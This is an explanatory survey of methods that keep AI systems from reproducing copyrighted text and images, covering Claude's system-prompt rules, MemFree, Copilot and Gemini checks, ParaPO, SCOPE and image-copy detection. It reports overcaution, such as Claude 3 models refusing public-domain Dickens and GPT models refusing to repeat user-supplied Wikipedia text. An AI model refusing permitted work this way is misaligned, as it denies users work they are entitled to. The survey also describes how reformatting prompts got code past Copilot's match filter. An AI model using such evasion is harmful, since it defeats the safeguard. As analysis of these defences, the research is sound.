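Anthropic's September 2026 system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains one of the most detailed published instructions against reproducing text. As quoted by Willison, it forbids reproducing song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, "in whole or in part". The ban includes a chorus, the last lines of a song, and a melody written out note by note. The prompt also instructs Claude, after declining such a request, to keep declining narrower or reworded versions for the rest of the conversation. A related rule covers drawings of known characters.

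Lyrics and poems first published before 1929 are exempt. Claude is supposed to rely on "what it knows of the work's date", not on what the user says, and to decline when unsure. So the model has to recognise the work and then recall when it came out. Both steps are easy if a user asks for a Keats ode by name. The rule also applies if a few lines of a 1970s song turn up in a birthday poem Claude is writing, but nothing in that request identifies the song.

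Even a correct publication date doesn't always settle whether a text is free to copy. In the United States, works published in 1929 and 1930 are now in the public domain too, so the rule is two years stricter than American law. In Britain and the European Union, copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. T. S. Eliot published *The Waste Land* in 1922 and died in 1965, so the rule lets Claude recite the poem to a reader in London, where it is still in copyright. The exemption also mentions only lyrics and poems, so read literally, the prompt forbids a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, though Anthropic may not have intended that.

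Anthropic also instructs Claude to refuse to reproduce lyrics that a user pastes in one line at a time and describes as their own song. This closes a loophole, but Claude can't check who wrote an unpublished song, so a songwriter who wants help with their own draft could also be refused.

All of this is evidence of what Anthropic wants Claude to do. Willison suspects that the company added the rules because Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell had just sued it over song lyrics. He tried one of the prompt's examples about drawing a character, and Claude followed it closely, but he doesn't report testing the rules on text. To measure their effect, someone would need to send Fable 5.1 the same requests, including ordinary writing tasks that name no work, with and without this part of the prompt, and count the copies. The published prompt covers only Claude's website and mobile apps. Anthropic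 doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the same rules apply there.

### Refusing text that anyone may copy

Some models have avoided copying by refusing too many requests. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 100 famous poems and 100 old bestsellers that are in the public domain in most countries. Some prompts asked for the text by title, and others supplied its first 50 words. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 81% of the prompts for poems and 75% of those for books, while GPT-4o refused 1.5% and 2%. In one example, a Claude 3 model declined to give the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*, published in 1859, calling it "copyrighted material".

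Some models are much more selective than others in avoiding copyrighted text. *LLMs and Memorization* (Mueller, Görge and colleagues, 2024) measured how much text models reproduced from 20 copyrighted books and 20 in the public domain. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Alpaca and Luminous reproduced the least copyrighted text relative to public-domain text. Larger models reproduced more copyrighted text, but they weren't consistently more or less selective.

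Models have also refused to repeat text that the user supplied. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that GPT models sometimes cited copyright when asked to repeat passages from Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying. These refusals can't have prevented regurgitation from memory, because the words were already in the prompt.

### A refusal is not evidence that the text is gone

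The article about Nick Adenhart shows why a refusal reveals so little about memorisation. Wei and colleagues had trained the model on that article. The model recited 123 words without the instruction and none with it, though its weights were identical in both runs. It had memorised the article equally well in each case, but someone who saw only the refusal could easily have concluded that it hadn't memorised the article.

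Chat training can hide memorised text in the same way. In CopyBench, Meta's chat version of Llama 3 70B produced near-exact copies in 0.2% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the base version. Chat training changes the weights, so it may have erased some of the memorised text, but a low rate of copying doesn't show that it did. Chen and colleagues cite Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), who found that chat-trained models had memorised more than their ordinary answers revealed.

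A refusal also does not show that the model has memorised the text. A model that refuses to recite a novel because of its title will do so whether or not it has memorised the book. Mueller and colleagues' comparison can help to show whether a model is withholding text or is unable to reproduce it. If a model recites Dickens at length but not a recent bestseller, it is probably withholding the bestseller. If it recites neither and rarely refuses, it may not have memorised much of either. Liu and colleagues suspect this of Mistral 7B, which refused only 1% of requests for old books but reproduced very little of their text.

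The comparison is imperfect because old books are freely available on many websites, so models have probably seen more copies of them. A model might therefore recite Dickens better than a recent novel even if it isn't withholding text from either. Testing the same weights with and without the instruction avoids this problem, and anyone can do it with an open-weight model. With a closed model, outsiders may be able to leave out the system prompt, but they can't undo the chat training or switch off the developer's filters.

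## Filters and training that reduce verbatim output

An instruction not to copy works only if the model can tell that it is copying. Developers can avoid relying on that by using separate software to compare the output with stored text and block any match. They can also make the model less likely to recite its training data by training it further or altering its activations as it runs.

### MemFree: blocking one token at a time

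The simplest filter waits until the model has finished, looks for the output in the training data and, if it finds a match, asks for another attempt. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, point out that this fails with strongly memorised text, because the model keeps producing the same words. Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks each token before adding it to the output:

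1. In advance, store every string of n consecutive tokens from the text to be protected.
2. During generation, take the model's preferred next token and join it to the n − 1 tokens before it.
3. Look up the resulting string in the store.
4. If the string is there, set that token's probability to zero and try the next candidate. Otherwise, accept the token and move on.

Suppose the filter protects the hypothetical story about Harrow Skerry, and the model has memorised the sentence about the lamp. To keep the example short, each word is one token and n is 5:

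| Last four words | Model's first choice | Is the five-word string listed? | Word the model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp on Harrow | Skerry | Yes | Rock |
| lamp on Harrow Rock | burns | No | burns |
| burns green for the | drowned | Yes | dead |
| and white for the | merely | Yes | slightly |

The result is "The lamp on Harrow Rock burns green for the dead and white for the slightly late." It shares no five-word string with the original, but 13 of its 16 words are the same and in the same place.

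Storing every string in full would take too much space, so MemFree uses a *Bloom filter*, a long row of bits that all start at 0. Each protected string goes through several hash functions, which turn it into a set of positions in the row, and the filter sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a candidate, the software computes its positions in the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the string is definitely not in the store. If they are all 1, the string is probably there, but other strings may have set those bits between them, which causes a false positive. The size of the filter depends on the number of strings, N, and the acceptable false positive rate, f:

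size in bits = −N × ln(f) ÷ (ln 2)²

At a rate of 1%, this comes to about 9.6 bits per string, however long the string is.

Ippolito and colleagues built such a filter for the Pile, the roughly 800 GB public dataset used to train the GPT-Neo models. They included only 10-token strings that appeared at least 10 times, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 GB, enough for about 1.3 billion strings. Including every 10-token string would have taken 40.5 GB.

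The filter reduced the number of training passages that the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo reproduced word for word from more than 12,000 to 4. Those four occurred fewer than 10 times in the training data, so the filter didn't contain them.

### What the filter blocks by mistake

With a false positive rate of 1% per lookup, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 tokens is about 39%. When a word is blocked, the model usually outputs its second most likely word, which may be equally good but can be wrong if the blocked word was part of a name or a date.

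Ippolito and colleagues ran the filter on the reference answers for several standard tests. It would have blocked at least one string in 87% of the summaries of arXiv papers. But it matched only 1.4% of the individual strings, and it would match 1% by chance, so most of the matches were probably false positives.

Other matches were real but harmless, such as the full names of American laws. The filter did worst on Russian, where it matched 43% of strings. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed for English and splits Russian words into many small pieces, so a 10-token string may contain only a few words. Checking longer strings would reduce this problem but let longer copies through.

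### Near copies and a false sense of privacy

A 50-token passage contains five separate strings of 10 tokens, so changing five well-placed tokens is enough to get a copy past the MemFree filter. Cooper and colleagues would still count a copy with five edits as near-verbatim. In practice, most of GPT-Neo's 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes. MemFree made the outputs much less similar to the original overall, because the text often diverged from it after a blocked word. When the text didn't diverge, it passed the filter through misspellings, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and".

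Ippolito and colleagues found the same weakness in GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 already had an optional filter against suggestions matching public code. They tested it on a famous function from the video game Quake that computes an inverse square root. Copilot stopped when they typed the beginning of the function normally, but it wrote out the rest when they put a comment symbol in front of each line or gave the variables French names. Even without these changes to the prompt, Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter because its capitalization or spacing differed from the original code.

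They then tested whether GPT-3, which had no such filter, would recite text in an altered form. Given the first 100 words of 42 open-source licences, one version of the model closely continued 30 of them. It still continued 25 when the prompt was in lower case and 13 when it was in capitals. A case-sensitive exact-match filter would have let those altered continuations through.

"Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy" is clearly right about filters that block only exact copies, since a phone number with an extra space in it is no more private than the original. However, the paper's Copilot tests are now four years old and don't show how the current filter would handle the same prompts.

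### Checks in Copilot and Gemini

According to GitHub's current documentation, Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on GitHub.com. The index doesn't cover private repositories or code published elsewhere, and it can miss recent code because GitHub refreshes it only every few months. Because the index is of public code, not the model's training data, a match doesn't prove that the model reproduced memorized code.

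Users choose what happens when there is a match. In "Block" mode, Copilot hides any suggestion with "a match, or a near match", but GitHub's documentation doesn't define a near match. In "Allow" mode, it shows the suggestion with links to the matching files and the name of the licence, if it finds one. This could give a developer much better information about the licence than asking the model, provided the matching file is the original and not someone else's unlicensed copy.

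The check has gaps even within public code. Copilot reports matches in its chat answers, but it reports a match for an inline suggestion only if the user accepts the suggestion, and it doesn't check suggestions that the user has altered. Copilot's coding agent, which works in the background on longer tasks, did not support Block mode when GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) appeared in February. Instead, it marks matching code in its session logs, so someone has to read the logs to find the matches. GitHub says that matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions, but this rate includes only matches that the check can detect, so the true rate of copying may be higher.

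Google's Gemini models have a check that can cut off an answer partway through. Developers who use Gemini in their own software then receive the stop reason "RECITATION", which according to Google's *Troubleshooting guide* means that the output "may resemble certain data". Google's *API errors* lists "copyright or recitation restrictions" as the cause, and has a separate code for images. Another Google reference page describes a field for citing passages "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data, which suggests that the check covers at least some of that data. None of these pages specifies all the material the check covers, how long a match must be or how near copies are treated, so if Gemini finishes an answer without a recitation stop, a user can't tell what the check has ruled out.

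When this stop occurs, Google advises developers to make their prompts more distinctive and raise the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. These changes may lead to an independent answer, but they could also produce the same passage with a few words changed.

A recitation check can also stop legitimate work. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer of a legal assistant reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly broke off while analysing contracts and leases that users had uploaded. In *Encountering the finishReason*, another user describes the same problem when extracting text from documents, even though the prompt said that the user had the rights to use them. Some of the stops came with a link to a copy on the web. These are only two complaints, but one would expect them from software that compares strings, because a match doesn't show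 whether the words came from the prompt or the model's memory, or whether the user has permission to use them.

### SHIELD: looking up the work

MemFree can also leave a user with a wrong answer. In an example from *SHIELD*, Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 for the first 100 words of a *Harry Potter* novel. With MemFree on, the model copied parts of the opening, made up the rest and presented the mixture as the real text. They argue that a refusal would be better, and designed a defence that produces one:

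1. A detector holds a collection of protected works, with a simple statistical model of the word sequences in each. It flags any long enough passage in the prompt that one of these models finds highly probable. It can check the model's output in the same way.
2. A verifier uses web services to look up whether the flagged work is still in copyright, and can save the answer for later requests.
3. If the work is in copyright, a guide adds examples to the prompt that show the language model when to refuse. If it isn't, the language model answers as usual.

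With the lookup, a model does not have to guess whether *A Tale of Two Cities* is still in copyright, a problem that instructions alone handle badly. Developers also do not have to retrain the model when a work's status changes, but the lookup still has to use the law of the right country.

Liu and colleagues report that the defence significantly reduced how much copyrighted text models produced. They designed it to withstand jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and collected 76 for their tests. But it can recognise only the works in its collection, and its last step is an instruction that the model might not follow. The defence's advantage over an ordinary system prompt is that other software identifies the work first, so the model can refuse from the first word.

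### ParaPO: training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Filters leave the model as it was. *ParaPO* describes a way to change it by training it to favour new wording over memorised wording. The researchers did this in three steps:

1. They took a million web documents, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and compared its next 32 tokens with the real ones. They kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced best.
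2. They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrase each passage.
3. They trained the model on the pairs with *direct preference optimisation*, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one text to another.

For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P_new(paraphrase) ÷ P_old(paraphrase)) − log(P_new(original) ÷ P_old(original))])

P_old and P_new are the probabilities that the model gives a text before and after training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At first the two probabilities are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original.

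A second version uses the system prompt to switch copying on or off. The researchers added "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to the prompt at random and, for "Yes", trained the model to prefer the original text. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to preserve the model's other abilities.

In the results below, the web and book columns give the percentage of passages where the model's continuation matched at least about half of the real one. The creative writing column gives the percentage of 11-token strings in new stories, poems and speeches that also appear in the Pile. The last column gives the percentage of requests for well-known public-domain texts that the model answered mostly correctly, so higher is better in that column.

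| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Requested quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (base model) | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B (chat model) | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| with an instruction not to copy | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| with ParaPO | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| with the switch on "Copying: No" | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
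| with the switch on "Copying: Yes" | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 |

None of the test passages was in the ParaPO training data, so the models had learned something more general than to avoid 16,000 particular passages. By contrast, *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget a chosen dataset, cut copying from the chosen books to almost zero but hardly changed copying in creative writing. ParaPO also depended on choosing passages that the model had memorised. With random passages, Llama's score on books improved only from 15.6 to 12.6.

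The basic version of ParaPO nearly eliminated the models' ability to quote on request, even from texts that anyone may copy. The switch restored this ability. But with the switch set to "No", Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model answers instructions, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. When the training left out ordinary preference data, "Copying: No" cut copying from web passages to 0.1%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 5.2.

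The switch is also good evidence that ParaPO doesn't erase memorised text, because with the same weights, the model can quote well or badly depending on two words in the system prompt.

ParaPO reduced 11-token matches much more than 5-token ones. The researchers speculate that the model learns to stop copying once it has produced a long stretch of memorised text. If they are right, ParaPO teaches the model something that an instruction alone apparently can't. A simpler explanation is that training makes every memorised token slightly less probable, which would reduce long matches more than short ones even if the model can't detect that it is copying.

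The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters, and larger ones memorise more. ParaPO also doesn't target copied plots or characters, since it trains the model to prefer a close paraphrase of a story over a verbatim copy.

### SCOPE: suppressing features inside the model

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) changes a model's activations during generation without changing its weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, or feature, tends to correspond to one recognisable concept.

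To build SCOPE, researchers ran copyrighted and general texts through the model, calculated an AUC for how well each feature's activity separated the two groups, and kept the 1,000 features with the highest scores. Whenever one of these features becomes too active during generation, SCOPE sets it to zero and converts the feature values back into ordinary activations.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CoTaEval, the benchmark that Wei and colleagues used to test instructions:

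| Protection | Win rate, news | Win rate, books | Score on questions about the protected news |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 8.7% | 59.3 |
| System prompt | 24.7% | 21.4% | 59.2 |
| MemFree | 64.3% | 54.8% | 53.5 |
| SCOPE | 70.2% | 68.5% | 59.2 |

SCOPE's 70.2% win rate measures how it compared with the other methods, not the share of copies it blocked. It suggests that SCOPE reduced similarity somewhat more than MemFree and much more than an instruction, with less damage to the model's factual answers. Other scores also fell only slightly, from 63.5% to 63.1% for accuracy on a broad knowledge test and from 25.4 to 23.5 for summaries of books outside the protected set.

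It is less clear what SCOPE suppresses. Zhang and colleagues found that the selected features correspond to concepts such as character dialogue and plot transitions. New novels contain these too, so the features may detect fiction rather than memorised or copyrighted text. Zhang and colleagues argue against this because amplifying the features made the output more similar to the originals, but amplifying "dialogue" would probably make any continuation of a novel more like the real one. They also note that the model still did well on related texts it wasn't meant to avoid, but those tests involved answering questions and writing summaries. Comparing new fiction written with and without SCOPE would better test whether it suppresses more than copying.

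### What each method needs and what it leaves

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What can still come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemFree | The protected text and control over each token | No listed string comes out word for word | Near copies and any text not on the list |
| Copilot's Block mode | An index of public GitHub repositories | Nothing beyond hiding the matches it finds | Code from outside the index and code altered enough to avoid a match |
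| Gemini's recitation stop | A corpus that Google doesn't fully describe | Nothing that Google specifies | Unknown |
| SHIELD | Copies of protected works, a copyright lookup and a model that follows instructions | Nothing, but it can explain a refusal | Works missing from the collection |
| ParaPO | The model's weights and a sample of passages it has memorised | Nothing, but it makes recitation less likely | Some memorised passages, and more with the switch on "Yes" |
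| SCOPE | The model's activations, a sparse autoencoder and samples of protected text | Nothing, but it makes similar output less likely | Text that doesn't activate the chosen features |

Only MemFree offers a firm guarantee, but a copy with one word changed in every ten would still satisfy it. ParaPO has no firm guarantee, but it can reduce copying of works that nobody thought to list, which helps when a developer doesn't know what the model has memorised. With an open-weight model, the choice also depends on who runs it, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out a filter or SCOPE. ParaPO changes the weights themselves, so undoing it would take further training.

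## Copied images: measurement, checks and prevention

MemFree can look up a string of words in a list, but pictures have no equivalent of an exact string. Cropping a photograph or brightening it slightly changes almost every number in the file, yet anyone would still recognise the copy. Image checks therefore rely on measures of similarity or on a judge's opinion. Also, the program that answers questions about a picture is often not the one that made it.

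### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most of the image generators that researchers have tested for copying are *diffusion models*, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, software takes a picture with a caption and mixes in random noise:

noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when a is close to 0. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption and predicts the noise, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Many models do the same with a compressed version of the picture.

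Generation runs the other way:

1. Start from pure random noise.
2. Predict the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it.
3. Combine the two: guided prediction = g × prediction with the prompt + (1 − g) × prediction without it.
4. Remove some of the predicted noise and go back to step 2, often a few dozen times.

A common setting for g is 7.5. The guided prediction is then 7.5 times the first prediction minus 6.5 times the second, which exaggerates the prompt's effect.

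Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, but if the model has memorised a picture, its caption can produce nearly the same picture every time. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains why for an idealised model. If the training error on one picture and its caption is low enough, the prediction made with the prompt will probably match that picture at the first step. The prediction made without the prompt is close to the average of all the training pictures, so step 3 pushes the result away from the average and towards the memorised picture. Later steps build on this half-finished picture, so the push affects their predictions too, even those made without the prompt.

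### Why the chatbot may know nothing about the picture

A chatbot that offers to draw something often writes a prompt and sends it to a separate image generator, which has different weights and training data. The chatbot has the prompt and perhaps the finished picture, but no record of what the generator trained on. If it tells the user that the picture is original, that claim isn't based on any information about what the generator memorized.

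Some newer models produce text and images with the same weights. Such a model could in principle have some ability to distinguish familiar pictures from new ones, but it has no list of its training pictures either.

### A photograph, a character or a style

A generator can copy a single picture, as Stable Diffusion did with the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. It can also put a known character in a new scene, as ChatGPT did with Darth Vader on a bicycle, or imitate an artist's brushwork and colours in a picture with a new subject and composition.

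Only the copied photograph is regurgitation, and anyone who has the original can check by comparing the two. A character can appear in any pose, so it has no single original to compare against, and copyright can protect it in every pose. Style is even harder to test for, and copyright generally doesn't protect it. Most research on preventing copying in image generators concerns famous characters, partly because people can easily tell whether a picture shows Mario.

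### Comparing pictures with SSCD

The usual tool for finding copies of particular pictures is SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise a picture after someone has cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered it. It turns each picture into a *vector*, a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that altered versions of one picture get similar lists. Software then computes the *cosine similarity* of two vectors:

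similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score around 0. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0.

Researchers look for copying by comparing an output with every training picture and keeping the highest similarity score. They then choose a threshold above which an output counts as a copy, so one that scores 0.75 is a copy at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.8. In *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026) treat outputs below 0.5 as new and outputs above 0.9 as memorised, and leave out everything in between. This gives them clean examples but removes the partial copies that people are most likely to argue about.

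SSCD is much better at finding copied pictures than copied characters. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 60 generated pictures based on famous artworks and 60 based on cartoon characters. Half of each set were copies. SSCD classified 54 of the artwork pictures correctly but only 35 of the cartoon pictures, when guessing would get about 30. SSCD was built to find the same picture, so its low score on characters isn't really a fault. Mickey Mouse in a new pose is a different picture from any in the training data.

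Like a text search, this method requires access to the training data. Outsiders testing a closed generator can therefore only compare its outputs with pictures they already suspect it copied.

### 16,605 copies in 50,000 pictures

For *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a diffusion model to copy by repeating 64 of the pictures in its training data, CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Eight appeared twice, eight appeared 8 times, and so on up to eight that appeared 800 times. Of 50,000 pictures the model generated, 16,605 were copies of one of the 64.

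The 33% rate results from this design and doesn't measure how often an ordinary generator copies. The repeated pictures made up about a fifth of the training data, which no developer would allow on purpose. Earlier work on commercial-scale models, trained on around a billion pictures, found near-identical copies at a rate of about one in a million.

The experiment shows that repetition caused the memorisation. The researchers compared their model with a public one trained on the same pictures without the repeats. To measure memorisation, they gave each model a picture, had it remove noise at a fixed level, fed the result back in and repeated this up to 50 times. An ordinary picture soon changes into something else, but a memorised one stays the same. The highest noise level at which a picture stays the same is its *critical scale*.

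In the model trained with repeats, the median critical scale was 0.14 for pictures seen once, almost the same as for pictures it had never seen. For pictures seen 8 or more times, the median for each group was between 1.04 and 1.43. In the public model, the same pictures scored between 0.12 and 0.27. Increasing the number of copies from 8 to 800 raised the critical scale by less than half, so most of the effect came from the first few copies.

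As with text, a model can memorise a picture without producing it. In a second experiment, López Amado and colleagues added unusual pictures to a smaller training set between 1 and 32 times each, then generated 100,000 pictures. The model reproduced almost none of the pictures added fewer than about eight times. Yet among the added pictures it never reproduced, the critical scale flagged 88% of the most unusual ones (coloured handwritten digits) and 22% to 49% of the others. The threshold they used would also flag about 5% of pictures that weren't in the training data.

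Software can sometimes spot a copy before the picture is finished. Jing and colleagues measured a model's internal activity at each of 18 denoising steps and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a running score. Every check could raise a false alarm, so they set the threshold using the highest score that each of several hundred non-copied pictures reached at any step. They aimed for false alarms on 5% of new pictures and got 4.4% and 5.0% with the two measurements they tried, while catching more than 99% of the copies. In one example, the alarm came at step 8.

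These results are very good, and better than anything comparable for text, but they come only from tiny pictures and clear cases. The alarm also comes from separate software with access to the model's internal numbers, so a chatbot that sent a prompt to the generator would not receive the alarm.

### Removing training pictures one at a time

An output can resemble a training picture that didn't cause it. As with text, the cleanest test is to retrain the model without the picture, generate again from the same prompt and starting noise, and see whether the output changes. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a way to run this test without retraining thousands of models.

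Each generator averaged the predictions of several smaller diffusion models, trained on different parts of the data. Removing an artist meant switching off every component that had trained on that artist's work. The assignment of artists to components must ensure that this doesn't remove anyone else. With four components and two for each artist, there are six possible pairs, enough for six artists. If one artist's work went to components 1 and 2, switching those off leaves 3 and 4, and every other artist has at least one of them. Twenty components, with ten for each artist, would be enough for 184,756 artists.

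For each generated picture, Dai and Gifford removed each artist, person or training picture in turn and recorded the largest change:

counterfactual radius = greatest distance between the original output and any output made with one item removed

A small radius means that no single item made much difference. Across 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 pictures, the average radius fell as the training set grew, whether the difference was measured in pixels or in meaning, and whether the item removed was a single picture, all the pictures of one person or all the work of one artist. The radius also fell when the share of data removed was held constant, so the result isn't only due to each picture being a smaller fraction of a larger training set.

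This makes it unreliable to trace an ordinary output to its most similar training picture. In one example, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a landscape whose closest match was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. With all of Jones's paintings removed, it produced nearly the same landscape. But with a generator trained on only 1,336 artworks, the output changed a great deal when Dai and Gifford removed the works of the artist behind the closest match.

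WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, MIT's press release about the work, says that the output often "doesn't change". In the paper, outputs that stayed exactly the same were rare. Dai and Gifford looked for such cases among simple black-and-white digits and found 14 in 3,731. For everything else, the claim depends on how small a change must be to count as "nearly the same".

The large results also come only from generators made of averaged components, and averaging might itself weaken the influence of any one picture. Dai and Gifford checked their result by retraining 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, but each on no more than 1,024 handwritten digits.

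More importantly, an unattributable output can still be a copy. López Amado and colleagues repeated some pictures 800 times. Removing one of the 800 copies of such a picture would almost certainly change nothing, so by this test no single training item is responsible, yet the output is plainly a copy. The same could happen with a famous photograph posted on thousands of websites. Dai and Gifford suspect that this kind of redundancy causes the effect, and that removing duplicates might make outputs easier to trace. They also accept that a model trained on a vast collection can still occasionally produce a near-identical copy.

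In the press release, Gifford says such models "are not simply copying what they are fed", which fairly describes most of their output. But this wouldn't help a developer whose generator had reproduced someone's photograph, because the photographer could show the match without tracing anything. If the study's findings hold for commercial generators, they rule out a scheme that pays individual artists according to how much each contributed to each picture. It may still be possible to trace outputs to large groups of training pictures.

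### Vision-language models as judges

A developer might ask a vision-language model whether an output is a copy. This is easier if the model also gets the original, because it only has to compare the two pictures. Otherwise, it has to recognise the work from memory, as GPT-4o did when it named films from single frames in the DIS-CO tests.

*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tests whether models can recognize copyrighted characters from memory. The researchers generated 200 pictures for each of five characters: Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. Some pictures showed the character and others only resembled it, such as a muscular man in a cape who wasn't Superman. The researchers asked seven models whether each picture had copyright problems.

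The models missed very few copies but raised many false alarms. Without labelled examples, Claude 3.5 flagged every picture of the real characters, but 36% to 58% of the pictures it flagged, depending on the character, were only lookalikes. For GPT-4o, the range was 29% to 63%. Showing the models labelled examples usually helped slightly.

The lookalikes were meant to be difficult, so these rates would probably be lower for a random mix of pictures. The labels are also debatable, because the researchers relied on people's sense of resemblance rather than a legal test. For the 50 most ambiguous pictures, they took a majority vote of ten people.

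The researchers also asked GPT-4o mini to explain its false alarms. It mentioned single features, such as golden armour for Iron Man or a web-slinging pose for Spider-Man, and the researchers conclude that models rely on such features instead of the overall resemblance. They may be right, but they had asked the model for "a plausible reason" for calling the picture a violation, and a model will produce one whether or not it affected the original answer.

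*CopyJudge* gives GPT-4o the original along with the picture being checked. It asks the model to describe both, discard elements that nobody can own, such as common patterns, and compare what remains. Three copies of the model then score the similarity and discuss their scores for up to five rounds, and another copy gives the final score. This method correctly judged 55 of 60 pictures in the cartoon set and 56 of 60 in the artwork set. The large improvement over SSCD on cartoons suggests that a model given the original can recognise a character in a new pose.

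The researchers had picked those 120 pictures by hand as copies or non-copies, so probably few were borderline. On a larger set of 4,000 pairs scored by people, CopyJudge was right 76% of the time. Only about 27% of those pairs seem to count as copies, judging by three of the simpler measures, which got almost exactly the score that comes from flagging everything. A judge that never flagged anything would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge caught many copies that such a judge would miss, but its accuracy was only about three percentage points higher.

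The two studies used different pictures, so their scores don't show exactly how much having the original helps. That it seems to help is consistent with Gupta and Pruthi's result for research papers, where models were good at comparing two documents but poor at finding the second one. Neither study tests whether models can recognise obscure pictures from memory. A model might recognise Batman, but it is very unlikely to recognise an obscure photographer's picture of a harbour, which a generator could have memorised just as well.

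### Rewriting the prompt and steering away from a character

The simplest way to prevent copies of a character is to refuse prompts that name it, but a model can often draw the character without the name. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, found that the words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario. They tested 50 well-known characters on the open generator Playground v2.5. It drew about 60% of them from their names and about 48% from 60-word descriptions that left the names out. Five keywords that often appeared with the name in a large public set of image captions worked almost as well as a description.

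He and colleagues then tested two defences. *Prompt rewriting* uses a language model to turn the user's request into a longer, more generic description, as OpenAI did with its generator DALL·E 3. A *negative prompt* lists things that the picture should not contain. It replaces the empty prompt in step 3 of the generation process, so if the negative prompt is "Mario" and g is 7.5, the generator subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for "Mario". This subtraction happens whatever the words mean, so the generator doesn't need to interpret a prohibition such as "no Mario".

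They scored each defence in two ways. The detection score is the number of the 50 characters that GPT-4V, a vision-language model, recognised in the output. The consistency score measures whether users still got roughly what they wanted. For Mickey Mouse, for example, it is the probability that another model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows a cartoon mouse, averaged over all the characters. These are the results for Playground v2.5 when the user named the character:

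| Negative prompt | Characters detected, original prompt | Consistency | Characters detected, rewritten prompt | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| The name and ten related keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone halved the number of characters, and the two defences together cut it from 30 to about 4 with no loss of consistency. On three other open image generators, the combination reduced the number from between 25 and 34 to between 2 and 5. It was less effective on a video generator, which still produced 11.

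The second row is the most informative. Steering the generator away from "copyrighted character" in general had no effect, but steering it away from a particular character's name did have one. Instructions about text also work best when they name the work. Here the researchers supplied the right name for every prompt, but a real service would first have to work out that a user asking for a plumber in a video game is likely to get Mario.

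Rewriting prompts often failed because the new description still pointed to the character. One rewritten prompt for Mario asked for a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. On average, rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the telltale keywords than those that worked (0.67 against 0.39).

GPT-4V agreed with people only 82.5% of the time, so the small differences in the table mean little. The consistency score is the right test for a user who only wanted a cartoon mouse, but it is too lenient for one who wanted Mickey Mouse and may not be satisfied with any other.

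### Asking an image generator to be original

Users can also ask for something original in the prompt. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz tried this in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (December 2025), with the same 50 characters and three open generators. Their *task instruction* was to transform the character into "an entirely original creation", with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. Their *chain-of-thought* prompt listed steps to follow, ending with a check that the finished picture was legally distinct from the copyrighted one.

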